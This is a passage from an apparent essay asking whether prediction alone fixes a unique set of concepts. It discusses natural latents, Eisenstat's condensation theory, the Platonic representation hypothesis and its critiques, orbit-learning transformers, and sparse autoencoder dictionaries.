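Instructions can depend on the choice of concepts too. Suppose the left lamp is on, the right lamp is off, and Alice asks a helper to switch off the left lamp and leave everything else as it is. A helper who thinks in terms of A and B turns off the left lamp, leaving both off. A helper who thinks in terms of A and C changes A but keeps C the same, so exactly one lamp must still be on, and the helper also switches on the right one. "Everything else" has no definite meaning until someone has chosen the variables. The tie is harmless when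 a request specifies the complete outcome, so Alice could prevent the problem by saying which of the four combinations she wants.

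## Can a theorem show that there is one right set of concepts?

Any two of A, B and C describe Alice's lamps equally well, so an agent that cares only about prediction can use any pair. Two recent theories are meant to remove this freedom by adding conditions on how a latent variable relates to the separate things it helps to explain. Each includes a theorem that agents whose latent variables meet its conditions must have nearly the same latent variables.

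### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that give the same probabilities to some observations but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when one agent can be sure of working out its own latent variable from the other's, whatever the other's turns out to be. The observations come in two or more parts, such as two batches of flips of the same coin, and the latent variable has to meet two conditions:

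- **Mediation:** once you know the latent variable, the parts are independent, so one part tells you nothing more about another.
- **Redundancy:** you can work out the latent variable from any one part alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. You can measure it in any region of the gas, and once you know it, observing the molecules in one region gives you almost no further information about those in a distant region.

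The main theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. The exact case with two parts has a short proof. Suppose M mediates between the parts, and R can be read off either part. Given M, the parts are independent, so a reading of R from one part is independent of a reading from the other. But the two readings always agree. If R could still take more than one value given M, independent readings would sometimes disagree, so R must have a single value for each value of M.

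If two agents each have a natural latent for the same parts, each latent determines the other, so the latents differ only in how they label the values, as Fahrenheit and Celsius do. If Alice's latent is natural but Bob's only mediates between the parts, Bob's determines hers but may contain more information. For example, he might track both a coin's bias and the year on its face.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other latent variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use the whole first part as his latent variable, because anyone who knows the first part learns nothing more about it from the second. He can also use the second part. To recover her latent variable in both cases, Alice must be able to work it out from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

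The earlier coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, shows how the conditions work when they hold only approximately. The flips are independent once you know the bias, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy depends on how much of the record counts as one part. The initial uncertainty about the bias is 1 bit. A single flip reduces it to 0.469 bits, while a batch of nine flips reduces it to about 0.005. So the bias is very nearly a natural latent for batches of nine, but a poor one for single flips.

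The theorem tolerates small errors of this kind. Wentworth and Lorell work through the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves an average of at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side in the first batch.

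The guarantee gets weaker as the number of parts grows. For 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend dividing the record into two parts of 500 rolls rather than 1,000 parts of one roll each. They assume that the agents can agree on a way to divide the observations.

Even when a natural latent is exact, the theorem determines only what information the latent variable contains, not how to divide that information into concepts. If two faultless cameras watch the four-colour lamp, its colour is a natural latent for their pictures. Each of the three pairs of yes-or-no questions identifies the colour, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them.

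### How much do two things share?

Exact natural latents are rare because they exist only when the parts are independent apart from some constraint that always holds, such as both cameras showing the same colour. According to *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, one percent noise is enough that they no longer exist.

Suppose two cameras each report whether a lamp is on. Each says "on" half the time, and their reports agree 99% of the time. Redundancy requires a variable whose value can be read off either report alone. Because the reports sometimes disagree, only a constant meets this requirement exactly, and a constant can't explain why the cameras usually agree.

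*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* relates the problem to two older measures. Gács–Körner common information is the most information that one can work out exactly from either variable alone, and it is zero for the two reports. Wyner's common information is the least information that a variable must contain about the pair to explain all of their agreement, which is about 0.99 bits here. One report gives roughly 0.92 bits of information about the other, which is between the two measures. So in general there is no single thing that two variables share, only a lower and an upper limit with a gap between them.

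The gap may not matter in practice. The first camera's report explains all of the agreement, and someone who sees only the second report has 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the first. The same is true with the cameras swapped. The two reports are different variables, but they almost always agree, and either is a good approximate natural latent.

A more serious difficulty arises when agents only approximately share predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example with a communication line that carries a million random bits. Suppose Alice is almost certain that the line copies its input faithfully, while Bob is almost certain that it is broken and its output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a thousand trillion. If Alice is right, the expected loss from using Bob's probabilities is only about 50 bits higher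 than from using hers, and the same holds the other way round. But Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he sees no connection between input and output.

The essay suggests that one could blame the measure instead of the theory. Alice and Bob expect very different things from the line, even though 50 bits is small beside a million. A reader of the essay also questioned whether this is a defect, since a short but decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a subject. Both replies are reasonable, but they limit the theorem to guaranteeing shared concepts only for agents who agree closely about what will happen. A reply in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* concedes that the guarantee doesn't extend to agents whose predictions agree only approximately. The theorem can't settle the dispute between the agents with the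 green and grue machines, because their predictions differ after time t.

### The information desk

Eisenstat's theory, condensation, deals with many latent variables at once. *Condensation* explains it with an information desk. Guests come with one or more questions from a known list, and clerks answer them from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags that name the questions it helps to answer. When a guest has finished asking, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Storing the notebooks doesn't count against this aim, and neither do the clerk's calculations.

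The answers represent the given variables, which the theory starts with and is meant to organise. The notebooks represent the latent variables, and the tags represent what Eisenstat calls the contribution relation. Together, the notebooks tagged with a question must contain everything needed to answer it.

Suppose the questions are where each of 36 seals is resting. The seals are on two islands, with two beaches on each island and nine seals on each beach. The staff know which seals keep together but not where the islands and beaches are. Each island could be in any of 1,024 squares on the chart (10 bits), each beach in any of 16 parts of its island's square (4 bits), and each seal at any of 8 spots on its beach (3 bits). The options for each position are equally likely, and the positions are independent.

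The position of one seal then has an entropy of 10 + 4 + 3 = 17 bits. The positions of all 36 have a joint entropy of 2 × 10 + 4 × 4 + 36 × 3 = 144 bits, because seals on the same beach have most of their information in common. Here are four ways to arrange the notebooks, with the number of bits a clerk would have to fetch:

| Arrangement | First seal only | Last seal only | All 36 seals |
|---|---|---|---|
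| One compressed notebook for everything | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| One notebook per seal, each complete in itself | 17 | 17 | 612 |
| One notebook per seal, each relying on all earlier ones | 17 | 144 | 144 |
| Notebooks for islands, beaches and spots | 17 | 17 | 144 |
| Lowest possible | 17 | 17 | 144 |

The third arrangement corresponds to an autoregressive model, which predicts each item from all those before it, as many language models do with words. It predicts as well as any model could, with a total log loss of 144 bits. But its record of the last seal can be understood only after reading the other 35, so a clerk who wants only that position has to fetch all 36 records.

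Total code length doesn't distinguish between the first, third and fourth arrangements, because all three take 144 bits. Condensation selects the fourth, which has a notebook for each island and each beach. The extra condition therefore produces something like ordinary concepts where compression alone does not.

Eisenstat defines two scores for an arrangement. The simple score adds up the entropies of the notebooks that the clerk fetches. The conditioned score counts only the information that each notebook adds to those carrying all of its tags and more, because the clerk will always have those available. If a beach's notebook gave the beach's full location on the chart, the simple score would count 14 bits for it, while the conditioned score would count 4, because the island's notebook already supplies the other 10.

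Neither score can be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. An arrangement is a perfect condensation when its conditioned score equals that entropy for every set of questions a guest might ask. The notebooks for islands, beaches and spots form a perfect condensation because the clerk fetches only the ones that concern the seals in question.

These scores use entropy, so they require a probability distribution but no reference machine. Condensation also has an algorithmic version, which measures the text in the notebooks by program length and so again depends on the choice of programming language.

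### Why two good libraries agree

Under Eisenstat's comparison theorem, two sets of latent variables must approximately correspond if both are approximately perfect condensations of the same given variables. For perfect condensations, the reason is much the same as for natural latents. If a clerk fetches exactly 17 bits to give a 17-bit answer, the answer must determine the contents of every notebook fetched for it. A notebook tagged with nine seals therefore satisfies redundancy, because its contents can be worked out from the position of any one of them.

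A perfect score for several questions at once also means the clerk never fetches the same information twice. Any information the answers have in common must then be in notebooks they share, so mediation holds. Two agents with perfect condensations can therefore work out each other's shared notebooks.

This correspondence holds when you read a notebook together with the notebooks that carry all of its tags and more. For example, one agent might always number the parts of an island from the north, while another numbers them from the north on some islands and from the south on others. Their notebooks for the same beach could then contain different numbers, but each agent's beach notebook gives the same location when read with that agent's notebook for the island.

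A natural latent is a simple special case of condensation. One notebook, tagged with every part, holds the natural latent, and each part has its own notebook for whatever else there is to know about it. Together the notebooks form a perfect condensation with only two levels.

The seals need more than two levels, and they have no natural latent as a whole. Seals on different islands have nothing in common, so the only variable that can be determined from each seal alone is a constant. A variable that explained all the connections among the seals' positions would have to contain the locations of both islands and all four beaches. Those locations take 36 bits, and a single seal's position gives only 14 of them. But the nine seals on one beach do have a natural latent, which is the combined location of the beach and its island. Condensation can fit such variables for different groups of seals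 into one system.

On real beaches, unlike in this chart, one seal's position gives only a rough idea of where the middle of its beach is, and the conditioned score exceeds the minimum by the uncertainty that remains. The same is true of the coin that favours one side nine times in ten. Recording its bias and one flip takes 1.469 bits, whereas recording the flip alone takes 1 bit. The extra 0.469 bits are the uncertainty about the bias that remains after one flip.

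The concept of bias starts to save text when guests ask about two flips. With the concept, the clerk fetches 1.94 bits instead of 2 for two flips, and 5.2 instead of 9 for nine flips. If guests only ever asked about one flip, the desk would do better without the concept, even though the coin and its probabilities would be the same.

### Which questions go on the list?

Both theorems compare agents that start from the same given variables. These need not be directly observable, and may be variables that the agent already believes in. *Condensation* notes that Eisenstat avoided calling them observations, and suggests reading them as "questions of interest to us".

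When a perfect condensation exists, some of the agent's interests that this reading seems to bring back in do not matter. A perfect condensation lets guests read as little as possible for every set of questions, so it remains the best arrangement however often they ask each one. A tourist guide may ask about one seal at a time and a conservation officer about whole colonies, and both can use the same notebooks for islands and beaches.

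The concepts still depend on the list of questions, even when the same 144 bits describe the same seals. Suppose the desk has to answer only two questions, "How far east is each seal?" and "How far north is each seal?", and the squares, parts and spots on the chart form rectangular grids. Under the probabilities above, knowing how far east the seals are gives no information about how far north they are, so a perfect condensation has one notebook for each answer and none for islands or beaches.

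In the smaller example of the lamps, the perfect condensation has one notebook for each given variable, whether those variables are A and B or A and C. The comparison theorem does not favour either pair, because it applies only to agents with the same given variables. Choosing between the pairs therefore means choosing which variables are given.

A footnote in *Condensation* reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests a universally correct way to represent things. Eisenstat prefers to call his own approach "intersubjective", meaning that agents can share concepts without there being one correct way for everybody. The footnote adds that his mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latent variables, apart from relabelling. The preference and the mathematics are compatible if "correct"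 means correct for a particular list. Agents that share a list can be right or wrong about how to organise the answers, but they can't use the theorem to show that an agent with another list has the wrong concepts.

### When no arrangement is perfect

Including every question that the data could answer does not remove the need to choose a list. In the lamp example, no perfect condensation exists if A, B and C are all on the list.

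Each of the three answers is a fair bit, and any two are independent. In a perfect condensation, it would have to be possible to work out the contents of a notebook tagged with both A and B from either answer alone. Since A and B are independent, that notebook would be blank, and so would the notebooks for the other pairs. Each answer would then need a full bit in its own notebook, so a guest who asked all three questions would have to read 3 bits, although the joint entropy of the answers is only 2 bits.

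*Condensation* traces this to negative interaction information. Interaction information is the amount of information two variables share, minus the amount they share once a third is known. A and B share no information, but once C is known, each determines the other and they share one bit, so their interaction information is 0 − 1 = −1 bit.

The desk can avoid the extra bit for guests who ask all three questions, but only by making another request more expensive:

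| Guest asks about | Lowest possible | Notebooks for A, B and C | Notebooks for A and B | Notebooks for A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Any two | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The best arrangement now depends on what guests ask. Suppose 30% of them ask about B alone, 10% about C alone and 20% about all three. The average excess is 0.2 bits with three notebooks, 0.1 with notebooks for A and B, and 0.3 with notebooks for A and C, so the desk should use A and B. If the figures for B and C were swapped, it should use A and C. If only 5% of guests asked about all three, it should keep three notebooks.

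Staff at an information desk can count how often guests ask each question, so for them these frequencies are ordinary facts. But when an agent asks its own questions, what it asks depends partly on its aims, so those aims can influence its concepts even if everyone agrees on the data, the probabilities and the list.

The same problem arises whenever data contain two independent fair bits, because one can also ask whether the bits are equal, and no perfect condensation exists for the three questions together. For instance, each seal is equally likely to be at the northern or southern end of its beach, so asking which end each of two seals is at, and whether they are at the same end, recreates the problem of the lamps. A list that includes every possible question will therefore almost never have a perfect condensation, so somebody has to leave some questions out.

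### The rules of the desk

The theorem also depends on how the desk works. Guests can ask several questions at once, and clerks must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. *Condensation* describes these two rules as hard to justify except by the results they make possible.

Suppose the desk instead treated "Where are seals 3 and 20?" as a single question with its own notebook. There are about 69 billion sets of seals to ask about, but storage isn't counted, so the desk could write a separate compressed answer for each. A clerk would then fetch one notebook and read only the minimum. None of these notebooks would have to correspond to an island or a beach.

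Penalizing storage would prevent this. If only storage were minimized, the best choice would be a single compressed notebook of 144 bits, and if only retrieval were minimized, it would be the 69 billion answers. *Condensation* suggests that shared concepts may emerge somewhere between these extremes. One would then have to decide how many bits of storage are worth one bit of retrieval, and that ratio isn't in the data about the seals.

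The score also doesn't depend on how much calculation is needed, so a very short notebook containing the rule of the Game of Life would score extremely well, even if a clerk needed years to work out from it where a glider will be.

### Concepts that shade into one another

Islands, beaches and spots are easy to tell apart because each level is much smaller than the one above it. The comparison theorem would be more widely useful if it required only that an agent can recover a shared notebook from any sufficiently large group of answers, rather than from each answer alone. This would help with coins, since a few dozen flips reveal the bias well enough. But the number of answers can be a poor guide to how much they reveal. For example, thirty measurements of one branch reveal less about a tree's shape than thirty spread over the whole tree.

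The relaxed condition also works best when concepts differ greatly in scope. We should be able to recover the notebook for the tree without any measurements of a particular branch, since otherwise the notebook will be partly about that branch. This is reasonable for a twig, but for a limb that makes up a third of the tree, there may be no clear division between information about the tree and information about the limb.

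Some data have no separate levels. Suppose a river rises or falls by one centimetre each day for a year, with equal probability, starting from a known height on 1 January. One agent summarises the year by recording the height at the end of June, then the heights halfway through each half, and so on down to single days. Another divides the year into thirds and starts with the heights at the end of April and the end of August. Both summaries work well because, once you know the height on any day, knowing the earlier heights doesn't help you predict the later ones.

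The two agents' main variables do not match. If you know only the starting level, the level at the end of June is uncertain by about 13 centimetres (one standard deviation). The second agent's two main variables reduce this to about 5.5 centimetres, and also knowing the levels on 10 June and 21 July, which this agent records next, reduces it to about 3. Each agent can approximately work out any one of the other's variables from several of its own, but no one-to-one translation exists. "The level at the end of June" is a good concept for one agent but has no counterpart in the other's ontology, although both have the same data, make the same predictions and want to answer the same questions.

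## Do learners that predict the same data arrive at the same concepts?

The two agents by the river have different concepts although they make the same predictions. Researchers have mostly studied whether real learners differ in this way using artificial neural networks, because they can train many networks on known data and examine them afterwards. A network turns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a long list of numbers called a representation. If two pictures have similar lists, the network treats them as similar, so researchers can compare the lists of two networks to see whether the networks group things alike.

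### Which things go together?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on one statistical model of reality. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which would narrow the choice further.

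Huh and colleagues measured agreement between two networks by finding an item's ten nearest neighbours in each and counting how many appeared on both lists. Among 78 vision networks, agreement was higher between those that did well on more tasks. To compare vision with language, they used 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions, finding similar pictures with a vision network and similar captions with a language network. Better language networks agreed more with vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. Chance would give 0.01. The paper leaves open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement.

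They also prove that networks would converge in an idealised world where every kind of observation records everything about an event. The proof covers networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together in time. Under a common training method, the similarity such a network assigns to two things equals the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance predicts, plus a constant. If trout and rivers occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, the logarithm is 3 bits, whether the network learned from pictures or from words. Real captions leave out much of what is in a picture, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. Even in the ideal case, it determines only how similar things are, not which features count as separate concepts. The network represents each thing as a list of numbers, and rotating all the lists together changes what each number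 measures but leaves every similarity the same.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why large networks look more alike than they are. When only about a thousand items are compared, networks that represent each item with a longer list of numbers score as more similar by chance on many measures. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so a high score by chance is more likely. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the items, so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and counting only the similarity that exceeded nearly all the shuffled results.

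Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs, each with one vision network and one language network. On linear CKA, a common measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities, the correlation between a language network's ability and its agreement with vision fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the lists of neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on how far apart they are.

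*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changed two things at once. Neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it connects all 1,024 items by the set of links with the shortest total length, then counts the links that two networks share. Pairs of networks that agreed more on neighbours also agreed more on links (a rank correlation of 0.97), and more capable networks generally agreed more on both.

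When You and colleagues also required the distances to match, most of the agreement disappeared. Scores fell to between a third and two fifths of their original size when a mismatch of about 10% reduced the credit for a shared neighbour or link to 37%. They fell to about 6% when a mismatch of 1% reduced the credit by the same amount. A stricter test will lower any score, but the advantage of more capable networks also shrank. This loss may not matter much for the choice of categories, since two anglers can agree that trout belong with salmon without agreeing on how similar the two fish are.

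A more serious problem is the small number of items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) started from the same 1,024 items but drew their neighbours from up to 15 million pictures and captions. For the main pair of networks, agreement on ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. A vision network can match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language network matches it with a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

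Agreement between vision and language networks stayed steady as the collection grew when Koepke and colleagues kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the items. The two kinds of network therefore share broad categories but arrange things differently within them. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the agreement that Gröger and colleagues found, and that You and colleagues extended, may be about broad categories too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the trained network and the data fed into it, so the network alone is unlikely to explain the agreement.

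Koepke and colleagues tested whether a lack of detail in captions limits the agreement between language and vision models. They used captions of up to 500 words, but agreement stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words. They also found that agreement with vision models no longer increases as newer language models get better at reasoning, although the trend partly continues on tests closer to predicting text.

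These results are evidence against a single set of concepts for all kinds of observation. The value-free proposal is only that agents with the same observations should choose the same concepts, and the evidence for this is better. Koepke and colleagues compared how networks rank all pairs of pictures by similarity, and found a correlation of 0.82 between vision networks from different families. The correlation between a vision network and a language network was little more than half that between two vision networks. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that translates between the representations of different text networks without examples of matching pairs. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026), one rotation per person was enough to bring representations of different people's brain activity into a common coordinate system. A search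 for the matching image in another person's data then ranked the right one first 82% of the time.

### Where the agreement may come from

Shared architecture accounts for a good deal of the similarity between networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language networks with random weights were more alike (CKA similarity of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Two agents with less similar architectures might therefore agree less, even if they learned from the same data.

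People also selected the data. They photograph what interests them and caption the pictures using human categories. If anglers mostly posted pictures of game fish held up on a boat, a vision network could learn to group these fish because the pictures look alike, and a language network could do the same because the captions are similar. Both networks would have learned a category that reflects the anglers' interest in catching these fish, without having that interest themselves. Koepke and colleagues say that broad agreement is to be expected from overlapping internet data. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that resemble human reasoning, which could make networks converge on human-like representations even if other kinds are possible.

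Agreement between such networks is therefore weak evidence that prediction leads to the same categories without being guided by anyone's aims. Comparing the networks with human brains doesn't solve the problem, because humans selected the data. Recordings that nobody chose for being interesting, such as pictures from a camera left running on a riverbed, would be a better test, though somebody would still have to decide where to put the camera.

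It can also be unclear what a shared representation is about. A pattern of activity that occurs for every picture of a trout could stand for trout, for river fish or for things that anglers photograph. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the Platonic hypothesis has no adequate way to decide such cases, and so risks mistaking a chance correlation for real representation. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may have to consider what tasks a system uses its representations for. If so, showing that two learners agree on which pictures are similar would not be enough to show that they share concepts.

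### Orbits without forces

A model can predict accurately without learning the concepts a scientist would expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on planetary orbits in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet, to see whether its predictions for new cases would follow Newton's law.

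The model's force predictions did not follow Newton's law, which says that the force is proportional to both masses and falls with the square of the distance. Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described the predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas. Three of them didn't include the distance at all. When a comparison model was given the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

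The data may explain part of the failure. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, but a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same orbit, so a network given only positions can hardly distinguish them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the network also made different predictions for orbits whose true states were very similar.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced another part to the training method. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, so it could not work out distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions during training to teach the network to recover from small errors. Each of their simulated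 orbits had a single planet and the same sun, so unknown masses were no longer a problem.

Their networks learned different things depending on how many past positions they could use:

| Past positions available | Fit for the forces (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

R² measures how well one can read a quantity from the network's internal activity, where 1 is perfect. The network with a long record in effect used the method of the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses. It fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve. The network with two positions computed the force and used it to calculate the next step, as Newton would.

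The first failure came from imperfect training, but this difference concerns the criterion itself. For a single planet with exact data, both approaches predict the same orbit. Real networks make small errors, and the Keplerian network predicted better because a curve through many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Someone who chose concepts by accuracy on these orbits would therefore choose ellipses over forces. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to do better in situations unlike its training data, but they call this speculation. A second large planet would pull the first off its ellipse, so an agent choosing by accuracy would then choose forces, but only if it had to predict such cases.

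Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on records of the board game Othello. When they had a network reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but produced a board with exactly the same legal next moves. The networks seemed to group positions by their legal next moves and neglect other differences. But two such boards usually allow different moves later on, so by Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem about causal states, merging them makes predictions of the rest of the game worse. The move the networks rated most likely was illegal in up to about a tenth of cases, which suggests they had not yet found the best predictions.

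### One skull, two networks

The networks' remaining errors could explain the Othello result. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, ruled out this explanation by comparing networks with practically the same output. Each network draws a single picture by taking the position of a dot as input and giving the dot's colour as output, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input.

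The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and a program altered the networks that drew them to make the next generation. One line of breeding led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then started a network with the same layout from random weights and used ordinary training to reduce its errors until it drew the same skull.

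The two networks draw the skull in very different ways. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate parts handle features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, unrelated patterns combine into a symmetrical skull only in the last layer. Changing one of its weights usually distorts the picture and breaks the symmetry.

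One objection is that the trained network may be just as orderly if we combine its numbers differently, much as Alice can describe her lamps by A and B or by A and C. Kumar and colleagues tried another way of combining them, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, while the Picbreeder network still produced meaningful variations. Another objection is that we may learn little about large networks from drawing one small picture. Kumar and colleagues report a hint that the problem extends further. The language model GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They concede that such errors are harder to find in newer models.

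*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets the result as two representations that agree on every observation but respond differently to interventions. Accuracy on those observations therefore can't distinguish them. Description length probably could, because information shared by both sides of the skull has to be encoded only once. Ordinary training didn't minimize description length, so the experiment is stronger evidence against accuracy alone than against MDL. It also doesn't show that a value-free search would find the orderly network, because people guided the search that produced the Picbreeder network by repeatedly picking the pictures they liked.

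### How many features does a network have?

To identify concepts in a representation, someone has to divide it into parts. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each representation as a sum of features from a large dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct each representation accurately and to use few features for each one. Researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the original network's true features.

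*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Adding some features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones made the reconstruction more accurate, so the smaller dictionaries had been missing information. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", while the 768-feature dictionary had nothing similar.

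Larger dictionaries have the opposite fault, because some of their features are combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough, but representing a blue square takes two of them at once. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one, so training favours it even though it contains no new information. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the features themselves. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts such as science, famous people and Germany.

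Leask and colleagues checked these parts by giving a language model descriptions of them and asking which of five features they came from. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the features. They conclude that no size of dictionary gives features that are unique, complete and indivisible, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and leave open whether some other method could find such features.

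Counting bits can rule out some of these dictionaries, because a sparser representation is not always a shorter one. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) asked how many bits it takes to send a representation to someone who already has the dictionary. If L features out of D are active, and the strength of each takes B bits, the message takes at most about L × (B + log₂ D) bits. A larger dictionary may reduce L, but identifying each active feature then takes more bits.

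In GPT-2, describing one token (a word or part of a word) with 65 active features from a dictionary of 25,000 takes about 1,405 bits, including 7 bits for each feature's strength. Sending the 768 original numbers at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would need only one active feature, but naming it would take about 2,000 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 for this case because they multiply two terms that their formula adds, but the 25,000-feature dictionary needs the fewest bits either way. The comparison somewhat favors it, because it loses about 7% of the variation and the other two methods lose nothing.

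They also trained autoencoders on handwritten digits and compared those that had the same reconstruction error. The one that gave the shortest description used features that looked like pen strokes, which can appear in several digits. Smaller dictionaries produced fragments of strokes, and larger ones produced something close to whole digits.

Description length can also determine when a combination should have its own feature. Suppose a tenth of all shapes are blue and a tenth are square. If colour and shape are independent, recording whether each of these two features is present takes 0.94 bits per shape on average. Using three features instead, for "blue square", "blue but not square" and "square but not blue", takes 0.95 bits, so the two features are slightly better. If nine tenths of the blue shapes are square, the three features take only 0.60 bits and are better than the two. A rule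 that only minimised the number of active features would choose the three features in both cases.

According to a follow-up, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the method reduces unwanted splitting, gives a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary, and makes the explanation unique, but how to ensure that the features are the ones that affect what the network does is still an open question.

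The calculation also requires someone to decide how much error to allow. With 7 bits for each strength, the formula of Ayonrinde and colleagues gives about 584 bits per token for the smallest dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained, and about 1,035 for the largest, which leaves less than half as much error. If both errors are acceptable, the smallest dictionary gives the shorter description, but a researcher who needs more accuracy has to use a larger one. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each feature separately, because nobody can keep track of thousands of interactions at once, so this requirement comes from the limits of human readers rather than from the data.

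### Machine and human categories

Large language models learn mainly by predicting text, so comparing their categories with people's may show whether human categories look like the result of the same process. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani and colleagues measured how much each set of categories compresses information and how much meaning it preserves. They found that the models' categories broadly matched human ones but missed finer distinctions. By these measures, the models also compressed more efficiently than people did.

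This could mean that people are poor compressors, or that human categories serve purposes that the measures leave out. Shani and colleagues favour the second reading. In their example, someone hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near the playground and remembers a "big scary dog near kids". The summary drops the breed and colour, which would help to identify the dog, and adds that the dog was scary, which the sentence did not mention. A parent has good reason to remember the danger, but including it would not raise a score based only on how well someone could reconstruct the sentence from the summary.

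Shani and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture every aspect of human abstraction and reasoning. The broad match between models and people is also hard to interpret, because the models learned from text that people wrote using their own categories. The match could arise because prediction alone leads to human categories, or because the models copied those categories from the text.

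## Who decides which observations are to be predicted?

Every criterion so far needs a body of data. Minimum description length, the universal prior and the theorems about shared latent variables can compare ontologies only after something else has determined which sensors to use, which cases and attributes to record, and how finely and how often to measure. People made some of these choices for language models, which learn from text that people chose to write, and for SNOB, which learned from skulls that people chose to keep.

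SNOB's classes depended on the selection of skulls as well as the list of measurements. Of the 217 skulls that Wallace and Boulton used, 169 were male, while three came from South American females and two from New Zealand females. SNOB formed no class for either of these female groups. Their skulls may be as distinctive as those of the Antarctic females, which did get a class, but a separate class for two or three skulls can't save enough bits to cover its own description.

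The timing of observations can also determine which concepts are worth having. If a camera on the seals' beach takes one picture a day, at noon, every picture is bright and the concept of night does not shorten the record. If the camera took a picture every hour, night would be one of the first concepts to shorten it.

### Thirty more attributes

Suppose someone adds thirty yes/no attributes to the table of a hundred animals. The original ten might describe the skull, and the new ones diet and behaviour. The new attributes follow a second division of the animals into halves, and each is again "yes" with probability 0.9 in one half and 0.1 in the other. The two divisions are independent, so about 25 animals fall into each of the four combinations.

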